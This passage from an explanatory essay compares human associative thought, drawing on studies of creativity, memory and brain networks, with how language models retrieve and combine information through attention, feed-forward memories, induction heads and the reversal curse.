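| Clustering | Chance that two neighbours of a word are also neighbours of each other | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Modularity | How far the network divides into separate groups of words | 0.62 | 0.58 |
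| Small-worldness | How well it combines tight local groups with short routes across the whole | 6.86 | 7.76 |

The more creative group's map was more compact and slightly less divided, so a search that starts from one word takes fewer steps to reach a distant one. This is roughly what Mednick would have expected. He also expected creative people to have more links, but these maps cannot show that, because both average 5.88 connections per word and differ only in how the connections are arranged.

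The differences are also less secure than they look in the table. When Kenett and colleagues rebuilt the maps 1,000 times from random halves of the word list, the average path length was 3.19 for the less creative group and 3.16 for the more creative group. They reported this difference as highly significant, but with 1,000 simulated samples per group, even a tiny difference will pass a significance test. They suggested that the gap shrank because the partial maps were so small.

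The more creative group had typed about 42,000 replies and the less creative group about 32,000, so the difference between their networks might simply reflect how much people wrote. As a second check, Kenett and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each person's first ten replies to a word. The more creative group's network was still more compact, but it was now also more modular. The researchers had proposed modularity as the network version of Mednick's steepness, so on that measure the result had reversed and now counted against Mednick's theory.

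Drawing one map for 33 people is also a problem, because their pooled answers can look flat even if each person has a steep hierarchy. This would happen if everybody had one dominant reply to "table" but the reply differed from person to person. Kenett and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not represent individuals, but expected individual maps to show the same pattern. Some later studies support this expectation. In one that Beaty and Kenett review, people with better-connected networks made more distant associations, which partly explained why they did better on creativity tests.

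Other results suggest that the structure of memory doesn't explain creative people's unusual associations. Benedek and Neubauer gave 150 students a minute to respond to each of six words, including "street", "king" and "lion", and compared the most and least creative thirds. In the whole sample, 73 per cent answered "street" with "car" at some point and 67 per cent with "traffic light". Benedek and Neubauer found no difference between the two groups in how dominant such common replies were, although Mednick's theory implies that they should be less dominant in creative people. The creative students gave rarer answers, but they also gave more answers, and Patel, MacPherson and Hoffman (2025), in *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, attribute the rarity mainly to the larger number of answers. Someone who gets through "car" and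 "traffic light" quickly has more time left for something unusual.

Coney and Serna, in *Creative thinking from an information processing perspective*, used priming, which leaves little room for deliberate strategy. If creative people have relatively strong links to unusual words, seeing a weakly related word first should help them more than it helps others. Instead, related words helped creative people less, however strong the relation. These studies give Mednick partial support. Creative people do produce more associations, and often rarer ones, but it remains doubtful that flatter hierarchies are the reason.

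Newer methods measure how far people's thoughts move in meaning as one word leads to another. In one measure, called forward flow, a person starts from a word such as "toaster" and keeps adding the first word that the previous one brings to mind. A program represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings lie close together, and averages the distances between later words and earlier ones. Beaty and Kenett report that forward flow correlates with divergent thinking scores, even after researchers control for intelligence, and with creative achievement among actors and entrepreneurs.

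But a person's forward flow can change with the language they use. Fernandez-Duque and Marian (2026), in *Free flowing thought in bilinguals and monolinguals*, tested 120 people who spoke Spanish and English. Their forward flow averaged 0.705 in English, the group's stronger language overall, and 0.689 in Spanish. The gap is small, and translating the Spanish replies into English before scoring may have affected it. Still, it suggests that how far someone's associations range depends partly on how easily they find words.

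### Drifting and steering

A rich memory also supplies plenty of wrong answers, so people need some way to pick out the right ones. Beaty, Kenett and colleagues (2022) point out that having many related concepts may hinder creative thinking as well as help it. Psychologists use the term semantic control for the ability to search memory with a purpose and reject what doesn't fit.

An association that usually helps can mislead people even when they know exactly what they are looking for. In one task, Patel and colleagues asked people which of four words matched "pepper" in colour: "ice", "tar", "salt" or "cabbage". The right answer is "tar", but "salt" comes to mind. Younger adults answered such items correctly 82 per cent of the time, and older adults 85 per cent.

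Control also helps to explain why good ideas tend to come late. Someone listing uses for a brick usually begins with walls and doorstops, and becomes more original after a few minutes. Mednick's explanation is that activation takes time to reach distant concepts. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative over time?*, proposed that executive processes, the abilities people use to manage their own thinking, help to produce this change. People may notice that they have run out of obvious uses and deliberately try another approach, which might lead them to suggest grinding the brick into powder for paint.

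More control does not always go with more creative ideas. Patel and colleagues found that younger adults who were good at resisting words like "salt" had ideas that judges rated as more creative. Among older adults, this skill made no difference to the ratings, and those who were worse at suppressing an automatic response on another test were rated slightly more creative.

### What happens in the brain

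Researchers link these two kinds of thinking to different networks of brain regions. The default mode network becomes more active when people's attention is not on an outside task, as when they daydream or remember. The control network is more active when people hold a goal in mind and choose between options. Beaty and Kenett describe a proposal that the default mode network produces candidate ideas, the salience network picks out promising ones, and the control network evaluates and improves them.

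Brain scans of people making associations give some support for this. The default mode network is more engaged during free association than during deliberate retrieval, such as listing words that begin with a given letter. People who change topics more often while associating freely also have characteristic patterns of connection among the three networks, so even apparently aimless association seems to involve some control.

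In one experiment that Beaty and Kenett review, people saw two words and had to find a third that related to both. When the words were fairly close in meaning, such as "confetti" and "helium", people often drew on personal memories, perhaps of a birthday party, and the default mode network was more active. With distant pairs, such as "melon" and "bookcase", they relied more on general knowledge, and regions involved in semantic control were more active. The more distant connections seem to have needed more control in this task, which goes against the popular idea that remote associations come from letting the mind drift. Gelernter also associated surprising connections with low focus.

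All of these results are correlations. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which show that a region was active while someone thought of "whale" in reply to "large" and "silent", but not that the region produced the idea. The region might have been reacting to the idea, or supporting something else happening at the same time. To find out whether a region matters, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether thinking changes.

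A few studies have stimulated the brains of patients who needed brain surgery or implanted electrodes for medical reasons. Ben Shofty and colleagues (2022) applied small electric currents to the brains of awake patients during tumour operations while the patients thought of new uses for everyday objects. Stimulating part of the default mode network reduced the number of uses but did not make them less original. Eleonora Bartoli and colleagues (2024) stimulated the same network through electrodes implanted in 13 patients and found that the patients had just as many ideas, but less original ones. Both experiments suggest that the default mode network contributes to divergent thinking, but they involved few patients and their results conflict, so they do not yet show what it contributes.

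### Does taking a break help?

The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not thinking about mathematics. Psychologists call it incubation when someone sets a problem aside and later finds it easier. Stories like this are part of why people such as Fokas believe that the important connections form outside consciousness.

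Taking a break from a problem seems to help, but only modestly. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found that a break helped on average, more so for tasks that require many ideas than for problems with one solution. The reason is less clear, and the evidence is mixed on whether it is mind-wandering, the state that Branwen's proposed daydreaming model would imitate. Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2012) had people list unusual uses for objects, take a break and then try the same objects again. Those who did an easy task during the break, which left their minds free to wander, improved more than those who did a demanding task, rested or had no break. But Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane (2016) ran three experiments and found no sign that people whose minds wandered more during a break benefited more from it.

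Breaks may instead help people forget wrong answers. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship (1991) put misleading words beside remote-association items so that people would get stuck, then let them try again later. The break helped these people more than those who had not seen the misleading words. If this is the main reason incubation works, Poincaré's insight on the bus may have required no hidden reasoning, only that he stop repeating the approach that had failed.

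### Where human association goes wrong

People get stuck even when an experimenter's words don't mislead them. Abraham Luchins (1942) asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The old method still worked, but 23 minus 3 was much simpler, and most people missed it. Many then failed a problem that only the simple method could solve, although people who hadn't done the earlier problems found it easy.

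Experts are also prone to this kind of fixation. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first idea. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter win. The players who missed it had the necessary knowledge, but their first idea kept them from using it.

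In functional fixedness, a person sees an object only in its usual role. Karl Duncker asked people to attach candles to a door using drawing pins and some small boxes. The solution is to pin the boxes to the door as shelves. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, 86 per cent of people who received empty boxes solved the problem, but only 41 per cent did so when the boxes came filled with candles, pins and matches. Seeing the boxes used as containers kept many people from connecting a box with a shelf, even though the connection is not remote.

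Most people find remote associations hard even when nothing is blocking them. Patel and colleagues gave 120 healthy adults thirty sets of three words, such as "bald, screech, emblem", and thirty seconds to find the word that links each set (here, "eagle"). Younger adults, mostly students with an average age of about 19, solved an average of 3.6 sets. Older adults, with an average age of 68, solved 6.9. The older group was slower and did worse on tests of reasoning, but it knew more words, and once Patel and colleagues took knowledge into account, age made no clear difference. Even the older group solved fewer than a quarter of the sets on average, though harder items or a shorter time limit will lower any score. These scores are a useful comparison when the same kind of test is given to a language model, which is trained on far more text than any of these people have read.

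Association can also produce false memories. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". About 40 per cent of the time, people later recalled the central word, such as "sleep", which had not been on the list. In terms of spreading activation, "sleep" comes to mind in the same way as "cheese", by receiving a little activation from every word. People can use this combined activation to find a related word, but they can't rely on it to tell whether they heard that word.

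The same thing can happen when people look for patterns in evidence. In the 1960s, Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings of people, each with a note of the supposed artist's psychological symptoms. They had paired the drawings and symptoms so that the two were unrelated. The students nevertheless reported that suspicious patients tended to draw unusual eyes, as practising clinicians also believed. Most people associate suspicion with eyes, and the students mistook this association for a pattern in the drawings. The impression persisted even when the Chapmans arranged the pairs so that the opposite was true.

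## Do neural networks also work by association?

People who wrongly remember hearing "sleep" have filled a gap with the word that best fits the other words they heard. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a simple neural network that can fill gaps in much the same way, using arithmetic short enough to do by hand. Language models use a closely related method, so they work by association in at least one precise sense, but it is harder to say whether they do anything more.

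### Restoring a memory from a fragment

A Hopfield network is a set of connected units, each either on (+1) or off (−1). A memory is a pattern of ons and offs. Storing it raises the strength of the connection between any two units with the same value in the pattern, and lowers it between any two that differ. All the memories share the same connections, so each new one adds its changes to those already there.

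To recall a memory, someone sets the units to a cue. Each unit then adds up the signals it receives, and turns on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. Suppose eight units store patterns A and B, and the cue is the first half of A, with zeros for the missing half.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
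| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cue | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the cue by a stored pattern, unit by unit, and adding the results gives a similarity score. Pattern A scores 4, and pattern B scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The signal that reaches the units is the sum of the stored patterns, each multiplied by its score. Here that sum is four times pattern A, so every unit takes its value from A, and the network restores the missing half.

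*Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) gives the general rule as new q = sign(Wq). Here q is the current state of the units, and W = XᵀX is the table of connection strengths, where each row of X is a stored pattern. If the units change one at a time, no change raises the network's energy, E = −½qᵀWq. The network therefore settles at a low point of energy, usually at or near a stored memory.

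Every memory affects every unit at once, so the network doesn't have to search a list of memories, as Fodor worried classical programs would. The drawback is that memories interfere with one another. According to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), a classical Hopfield network of d units can hold about 0.138d random patterns if a few errors are acceptable, so a thousand units would hold about 138.

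### Attention as retrieval

Present language models are mostly transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text and revises these lists in a series of layers. (It actually divides text into tokens, which may be parts of words.) In each layer, a step called attention updates the list for one word with information from other words:

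output = softmax(β q·K)V

The query, q, is a list of numbers that the model calculates from the word it is updating. K contains a key for every word the model can draw on, and V contains a value for each, which is the information that word will pass on. The product q·K gives a similarity score for each key, found by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding the results, as in the Hopfield example. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a word with score s is e^(βs) divided by the total of e^(βs) for all the words, where β is a positive number. The larger β is, the more the highest score dominates. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

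Suppose a cue has similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to three stored items.

| | Item 1 (similarity 2) | Item 2 (similarity 1) | Item 3 (similarity 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight at β = 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The output is a blend of the three items at β = 1 and almost entirely the first item at β = 4. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the outputs would be 14.2 and 10.2.

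Sartori and Orrù show why attention helps with language. In "The horse that the boy is chasing is fat", the noun nearest to "fat" is "boy", but attention can link "fat" more strongly to "horse" because the weights depend on the learned queries and keys, not simply on distance in the text.

Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the attention formula is also the update rule of a modern kind of Hopfield network, in which units can take any value. For a cue ξ and a matrix X whose columns are the stored patterns, the rule is new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ). As before, each memory contributes according to its similarity to the cue, but softmax exaggerates the differences between the scores. This reduces interference so much that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with d.

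The equivalence holds when β is 1/√d, where d is the length of the keys, and it covers a single update by one attention unit (a "head"). In the simplest version, the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. A real transformer calculates queries, keys and values separately, using learned weights, so what it retrieves need not resemble what it matched. A Hopfield network can repeat its update until it settles, while an attention layer runs once, but Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is usually enough if the stored patterns are well separated.

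If the patterns are not well separated, the network settles on an average of several. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats these averages as a defect and proposes a version that retrieves stored patterns exactly. But the averages may be useful for associative thought, since the average of several similar memories contains what they have in common. Ramsauer and colleagues found such averaging in transformers, where heads in the early layers mostly averaged over everything and heads in later layers over smaller groups.

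The resemblance between attention and spreading activation is limited. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, call the comparison heuristic. Attention is a fixed calculation over the context window, whereas activation in people can flow back to where it started, varies randomly, and depends on the chemical state of the brain. Huang and colleagues also suggest, as a question for research, that larger models may have flatter associative hierarchies in Mednick's sense.

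### Links in the text and links in the weights

Attention retrieves from the text in front of the model, so the model can use associations that were absent from its training data. The best-understood example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Threlkeld", and the word "Mrs" appears again a page later. An attention head in an early layer has already added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Threlkeld" carries a record of "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the new "Mrs" that matches this record. The head then copies "Threlkeld", making it the likely next word.

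The model has learned the association from one example without changing any weights, the kind of learning Carruthers thought networks could not explain. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form suddenly during training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. They tested this connection in small models by removing or altering the heads, but most of their evidence for large models was correlational.

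Later studies found attention heads that do more than copy exact text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues distinguished heads that copy exact text from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. When they disabled the exact-text heads, models tended to paraphrase a passage they would otherwise have repeated. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied twelve models that had to work out a task from a few examples. The models relied mainly on heads that encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite", and less on induction heads. Many of these task heads had been induction heads earlier in training. At least some heads therefore seem to begin by copying text literally and later take on a more abstract function.

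A model's general knowledge has to be in its weights. Much of it appears to be in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention and process each word's list of numbers separately. Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that these layers, like attention, compare an input with keys and add up the matching values. But training fixes the keys and values in these layers, so they don't change with the text.

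The simplest memory of this kind stores two facts as W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, where k₁ might stand for the Eiffel Tower and v₁ for Paris. Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁). If the keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0, the result is exactly v₁. If their dot product is 0.3, the result is v₁ + 0.3v₂, which mixes in some of the wrong value, so facts about similar things are the easiest to confuse. The link also runs only from key to value, and language models often fail to recall a fact in reverse.

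Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for such links in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled a model's representation of a subject such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the model mattered most. By changing the weights there, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. However, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers this method picks out are often not the best ones to edit, so it may not show where a fact is stored. Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti (2025) proved that simplified transformers can store a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of weights by using both attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories.

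### Comparing models with brains

Brains and language models both retrieve by association, so they might organise ideas in similar ways. To test this, researchers usually measure how different the brain's activity is for each pair of items, such as "kite" and "brick", and how different a model's internal activity is for the same pairs. They then check whether these two sets of distances correlate, meaning that pairs far apart in the brain also tend to be far apart in the model.

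Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used this method with brain scans from 170 people. In one task, people thought of an original use for an object. One person suggested using a kite as paper to write on. In the control task, they named a typical property, such as "rectangular". The researchers gave the same instructions to about twenty open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights.

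Before the models began to answer, the larger ones and those with more original answers were more similar to the default mode network (r = 0.55 for size and r = 0.52 for originality), which other studies connect with free association. Neither correlation was significant in the control task or in a brain network that controls movement. This suggests that the results are related to creative thinking in particular.

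One reason for caution is that the two correlations come from different ways of summarising a model's activity, and each was weaker with the other method. Both also weakened once the models had produced their answers. Under most conditions, the overall level of similarity was about the same in the creative and control tasks, so only its relation to model size and originality set the creative task apart. The activity of a model trained on step-by-step reasoning correlated negatively with the brain activity behind people's more creative answers. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that training for problems with one right answer may harm divergent thinking, but they compared only a few models.

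The evidence from abstract patterns is weaker. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to complete sequences of icons with structures such as ABCDDCBA, while electrodes recorded their brain activity each time they looked at an icon. The researchers gave eight open models the same sequences as words. People were right 82 per cent of the time. The three largest models scored between 75 and 82 per cent, and the other five scored below 40. Three closed models, whose internal activity the researchers could not inspect, scored 99 per cent or more.

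The correlations between brain and model distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was statistically significant. Pinier and colleagues argue that the consistency across all eight models is suggestive, especially since other recordings from the same people gave correlations near or below zero. But the eight results are not independent, because the models had very similar internal distances and were all compared with the same brain data. Each correlation also used only 28 distances, one for each pair of the eight kinds of pattern.

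Similar distances wouldn't show that brains and models think in the same way, even if the correlations were much stronger. Forks are more like spoons than like clouds, and any system that has learned about them should reflect this, however it works. Pinier and colleagues also found that the difficulty of patterns for the most accurate open model, Llama-3.3-70B, correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (r = 0.27). The correlation was much stronger (r = 0.70) for another model that scored seven percentage points lower.

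### A shared workspace inside a language model

Researchers can learn more by changing what happens inside a model than by only observing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in separate, unconscious processes. In this theory, a few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, where many processes can use them and the person can report them.

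The researchers built a tool, the J-lens, to look for something similar. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of internal activity that, on average over a thousand passages, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The lens shows which words an internal state inclines the model to say. The J-space is their name for the part of the model's activity that a small number of these directions can describe.

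When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-space, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with fifty questions that each required an unstated middle step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with the smaller Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

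The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction contained some of the answer "6". Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has worked out the answer. They also split the model's representation of the middle step into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

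A workspace should also make one idea available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and Claude gave the answers for China. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle these concepts outside the J-space, or the lens may not detect them properly.

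One of the experiments looks very much like spreading activation. When Claude had read only "shark" from a list of words, the J-space already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Part of this may come from the lens, since the directions for related words probably overlap. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour pushed out most of the animals. With unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of those Claude had already read at any point.

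Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the strongest J-space directions across a band of layers. Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive, and picked the odd one out of a group. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression, and it became worse at completing analogies than the smaller Haiku model. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps stored information that the J-space otherwise would. Anthropic's public summary makes the broader claim that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", but Claude's scores on a standard multiple-choice exam barely changed.

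These results suggest that a language model has simple, automatic associations and a smaller set of active concepts that it can combine for a given task. This is a little like the difference between drifting and steering in human thought. But the model is less like the brain than the word "workspace" implies. Within a single step, information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth. The J-space also accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks will need it.

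Other researchers have begun to examine the claim. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed it with one of the Anthropic researchers while it was still in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to expert review than to an independent test. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

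They also admit that the lens shows only a collection of concepts. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in the J-space doesn't reveal how the model relates them to each other. Critics have long thought that associative systems fail at relating concepts.

### Who loves whom

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whereas someone who has memorised one phrase from a phrasebook may not be able to form a related one. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity, and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts, which the mind can rearrange according to rules. The same three parts make up both thoughts about John and Mary, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

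Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that an associative network gives no such guarantee. It could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no unit for "Mary loves John". If it had units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" instead, both thoughts would activate the same three units. Someone could wire or train a network to handle both sentences, but nothing about networks would require it. And if a network did represent the parts and their roles, they said, it would merely be another way of building a rule-based system.

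This last point weakens their argument as a case against machines. If a network can implement a system that thinks systematically, then a machine made of networks can think systematically. Their argument is about what explains human thought, and it doesn't settle what a trained network can do.

Present models can represent more than a collection of linked words, since they keep track of who did what. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) gave models statements such as "Alice lives in France" and "Bob lives in Thailand". The models' internal activity included something like a matching tag for Alice and France, and a different one for Bob and Thailand. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger (2025) found that tags based on order of mention become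 unreliable as a passage mentions more people and things, and that models then also use the associated words themselves to find the right match.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity more directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They invented a small language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant that the preceding item should appear three times. People saw 14 examples and then interpreted new combinations, some of which used words they had seen only on their own. They answered correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

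Lake and Baroni trained a fairly small transformer on a long series of such languages, each with different meanings and rules, so that it could do well only by working out each language from its examples. They then fixed its weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, and it scored about 82 per cent. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, partly because the researchers had included human-like mistakes in its training. The result is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't be systematic. But the network failed when answers had to be longer than any in its training, even though the rules were the same. A person who understands "three times" could in principle give a longer answer, though they might lose count.

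Researchers still disagree about how much this achieved. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Tim Woydt and colleagues argue that networks trained in this way are systematic only in a narrow sense that depends on how the training is set up. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), however, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug report that ordinary networks, without Lake and Baroni's special training, learned to handle new combinations as the networks and their training data grew, provided that the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that systematicity is not built into a system that needs so much practice. That seems right, but children also get a great deal of practice with language, and the networks' limitation is not a permanent barrier if more varied examples can reduce it.

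### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a different reason for thinking that association is not enough. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie place it on the lowest rung of a ladder. Association concerns what we can expect when we see something. The middle rung, intervention, concerns what will happen if we do something. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if things had been different.

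A barometer shows the difference between observing a low reading and causing one. Suppose that storms come on 20 days in 100, and that the barometer reads low on 18 of those days and on 8 of the 80 calm ones. Storms then come on 18 of the 26 days with a low reading, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is 69 per cent. If we push the needle down by hand, the chance remains 20 per cent. Pearl writes the first quantity as P(storm | low) and the second as P(storm | do(low)). We can't learn from the daily records alone that the two differ, because the records would look the same if low readings caused storms. We also need an experiment or some prior knowledge of how barometers work. Answering the counterfactual question of whether yesterday's storm would have come if the air pressure had not fallen requires still more knowledge.

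A language model learns to predict text that people have written, which sounds like pure association, and early results suggested that this was a serious handicap. Sartori and Orrù are enthusiastic about associative models, but they list causal thinking and planning among the models' limitations and quote a study in which GPT-3 "fails miserably" at a causal reasoning task. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues found that seventeen models did little better than chance at working out which causal claims followed from a list of correlations. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about present ones.

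Pearl's argument also applies less directly to text than to barometer readings. People write about experiments they have done, machines they have repaired and mistakes they have made, so a model can learn from text that pushing the needle does not change the weather. Pearl made much the same point in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, saying that language models escape the limits of his ladder to some extent because the people who wrote their training text already had causal models of the world. A critic may answer that the model is only repeating other people's conclusions. People also learn much of what they know about barometers from others, but the objection leaves open whether a model can discover a cause that nobody has written about.

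To find out what causes what, a network would have to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a system can learn to experiment by watching. They trained a network only on records of an expert's experiments, with no chance to try its own. When they later allowed it to act, it ran suitable experiments on causal relations that had not appeared in its training, and used the results to reach its goal. Language models can now do something similar when they write software. A model can change one line of a program and run it again to see whether the fault has gone, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. A model that has only daily records of barometer readings and the weather to go on faces the same limit as a person with those records and no other knowledge of barometers.

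## Can a language model connect facts it learned separately?

Hobbes's speaker probably learned about the king's surrender and the thirty pence years apart, and he had to connect them to ask about the Roman penny. A language model may have access to both facts and still fail to connect them. Whether it succeeds depends largely on where the facts are. If both are in the context window, attention can match one against the other directly. If the model learned them from separate documents during training, they are stored in its weights, and it has to retrieve each one with whatever cue the question provides.

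### Facts that work in only one direction

Even a single fact can be hard for a language model to retrieve in a different order from the one it was trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts; that is, they continued its training on a small set of new text. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings, but always in the same order.

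The researchers asked the largest version of GPT-3 for the name that matched a description. It was right 96.7 per cent of the time when the training sentences had also put the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"). When the training sentences had put the name first, it was never right, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

Language models probably fail to reverse facts because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that A leads to B, but doesn't reward the model for getting from B to A. The model does have the logic to reverse the fact, since it can answer the reversed question when "A is B" is in its context window.

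Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals.

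People also find some things harder in reverse. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and in memory experiments they recall lists better in the order they learned them. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as strong as the one in GPT-3, which could not use the reversed facts at all.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models still had more trouble with reversed questions than with ones that followed the order of the original text, but they did no worse in reverse when the questions were multiple-choice. A model might fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, but pick out Oasis from a list. It has stored the link but can't always retrieve it, much as a person can have a name on the tip of their tongue.

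The main problem for the best models in general was retrieval. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when they were given the Wikipedia passage leading up to each one. But they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts without writing out intermediate steps. Across the models, writing out steps recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. This may help because a model can list candidates, such as bands from Manchester, and then recognise the right one. People working on the "cottage, Swiss, cake" puzzle also alternate between guessing and checking.

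### Joining two facts

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. It is easy if the model can write "John Lennon" before it answers. Answering without writing that intermediate step is a harder test.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts and were then tested on the combined question. They recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did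 well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Models did better when one of the two facts was real. The researchers trained Llama 3 on the invented fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without writing anything first. It could recall over 99 per cent of the invented facts and already had about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64 per cent if it had always combined the facts it could recall. Models could also combine two invented facts without writing anything first if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

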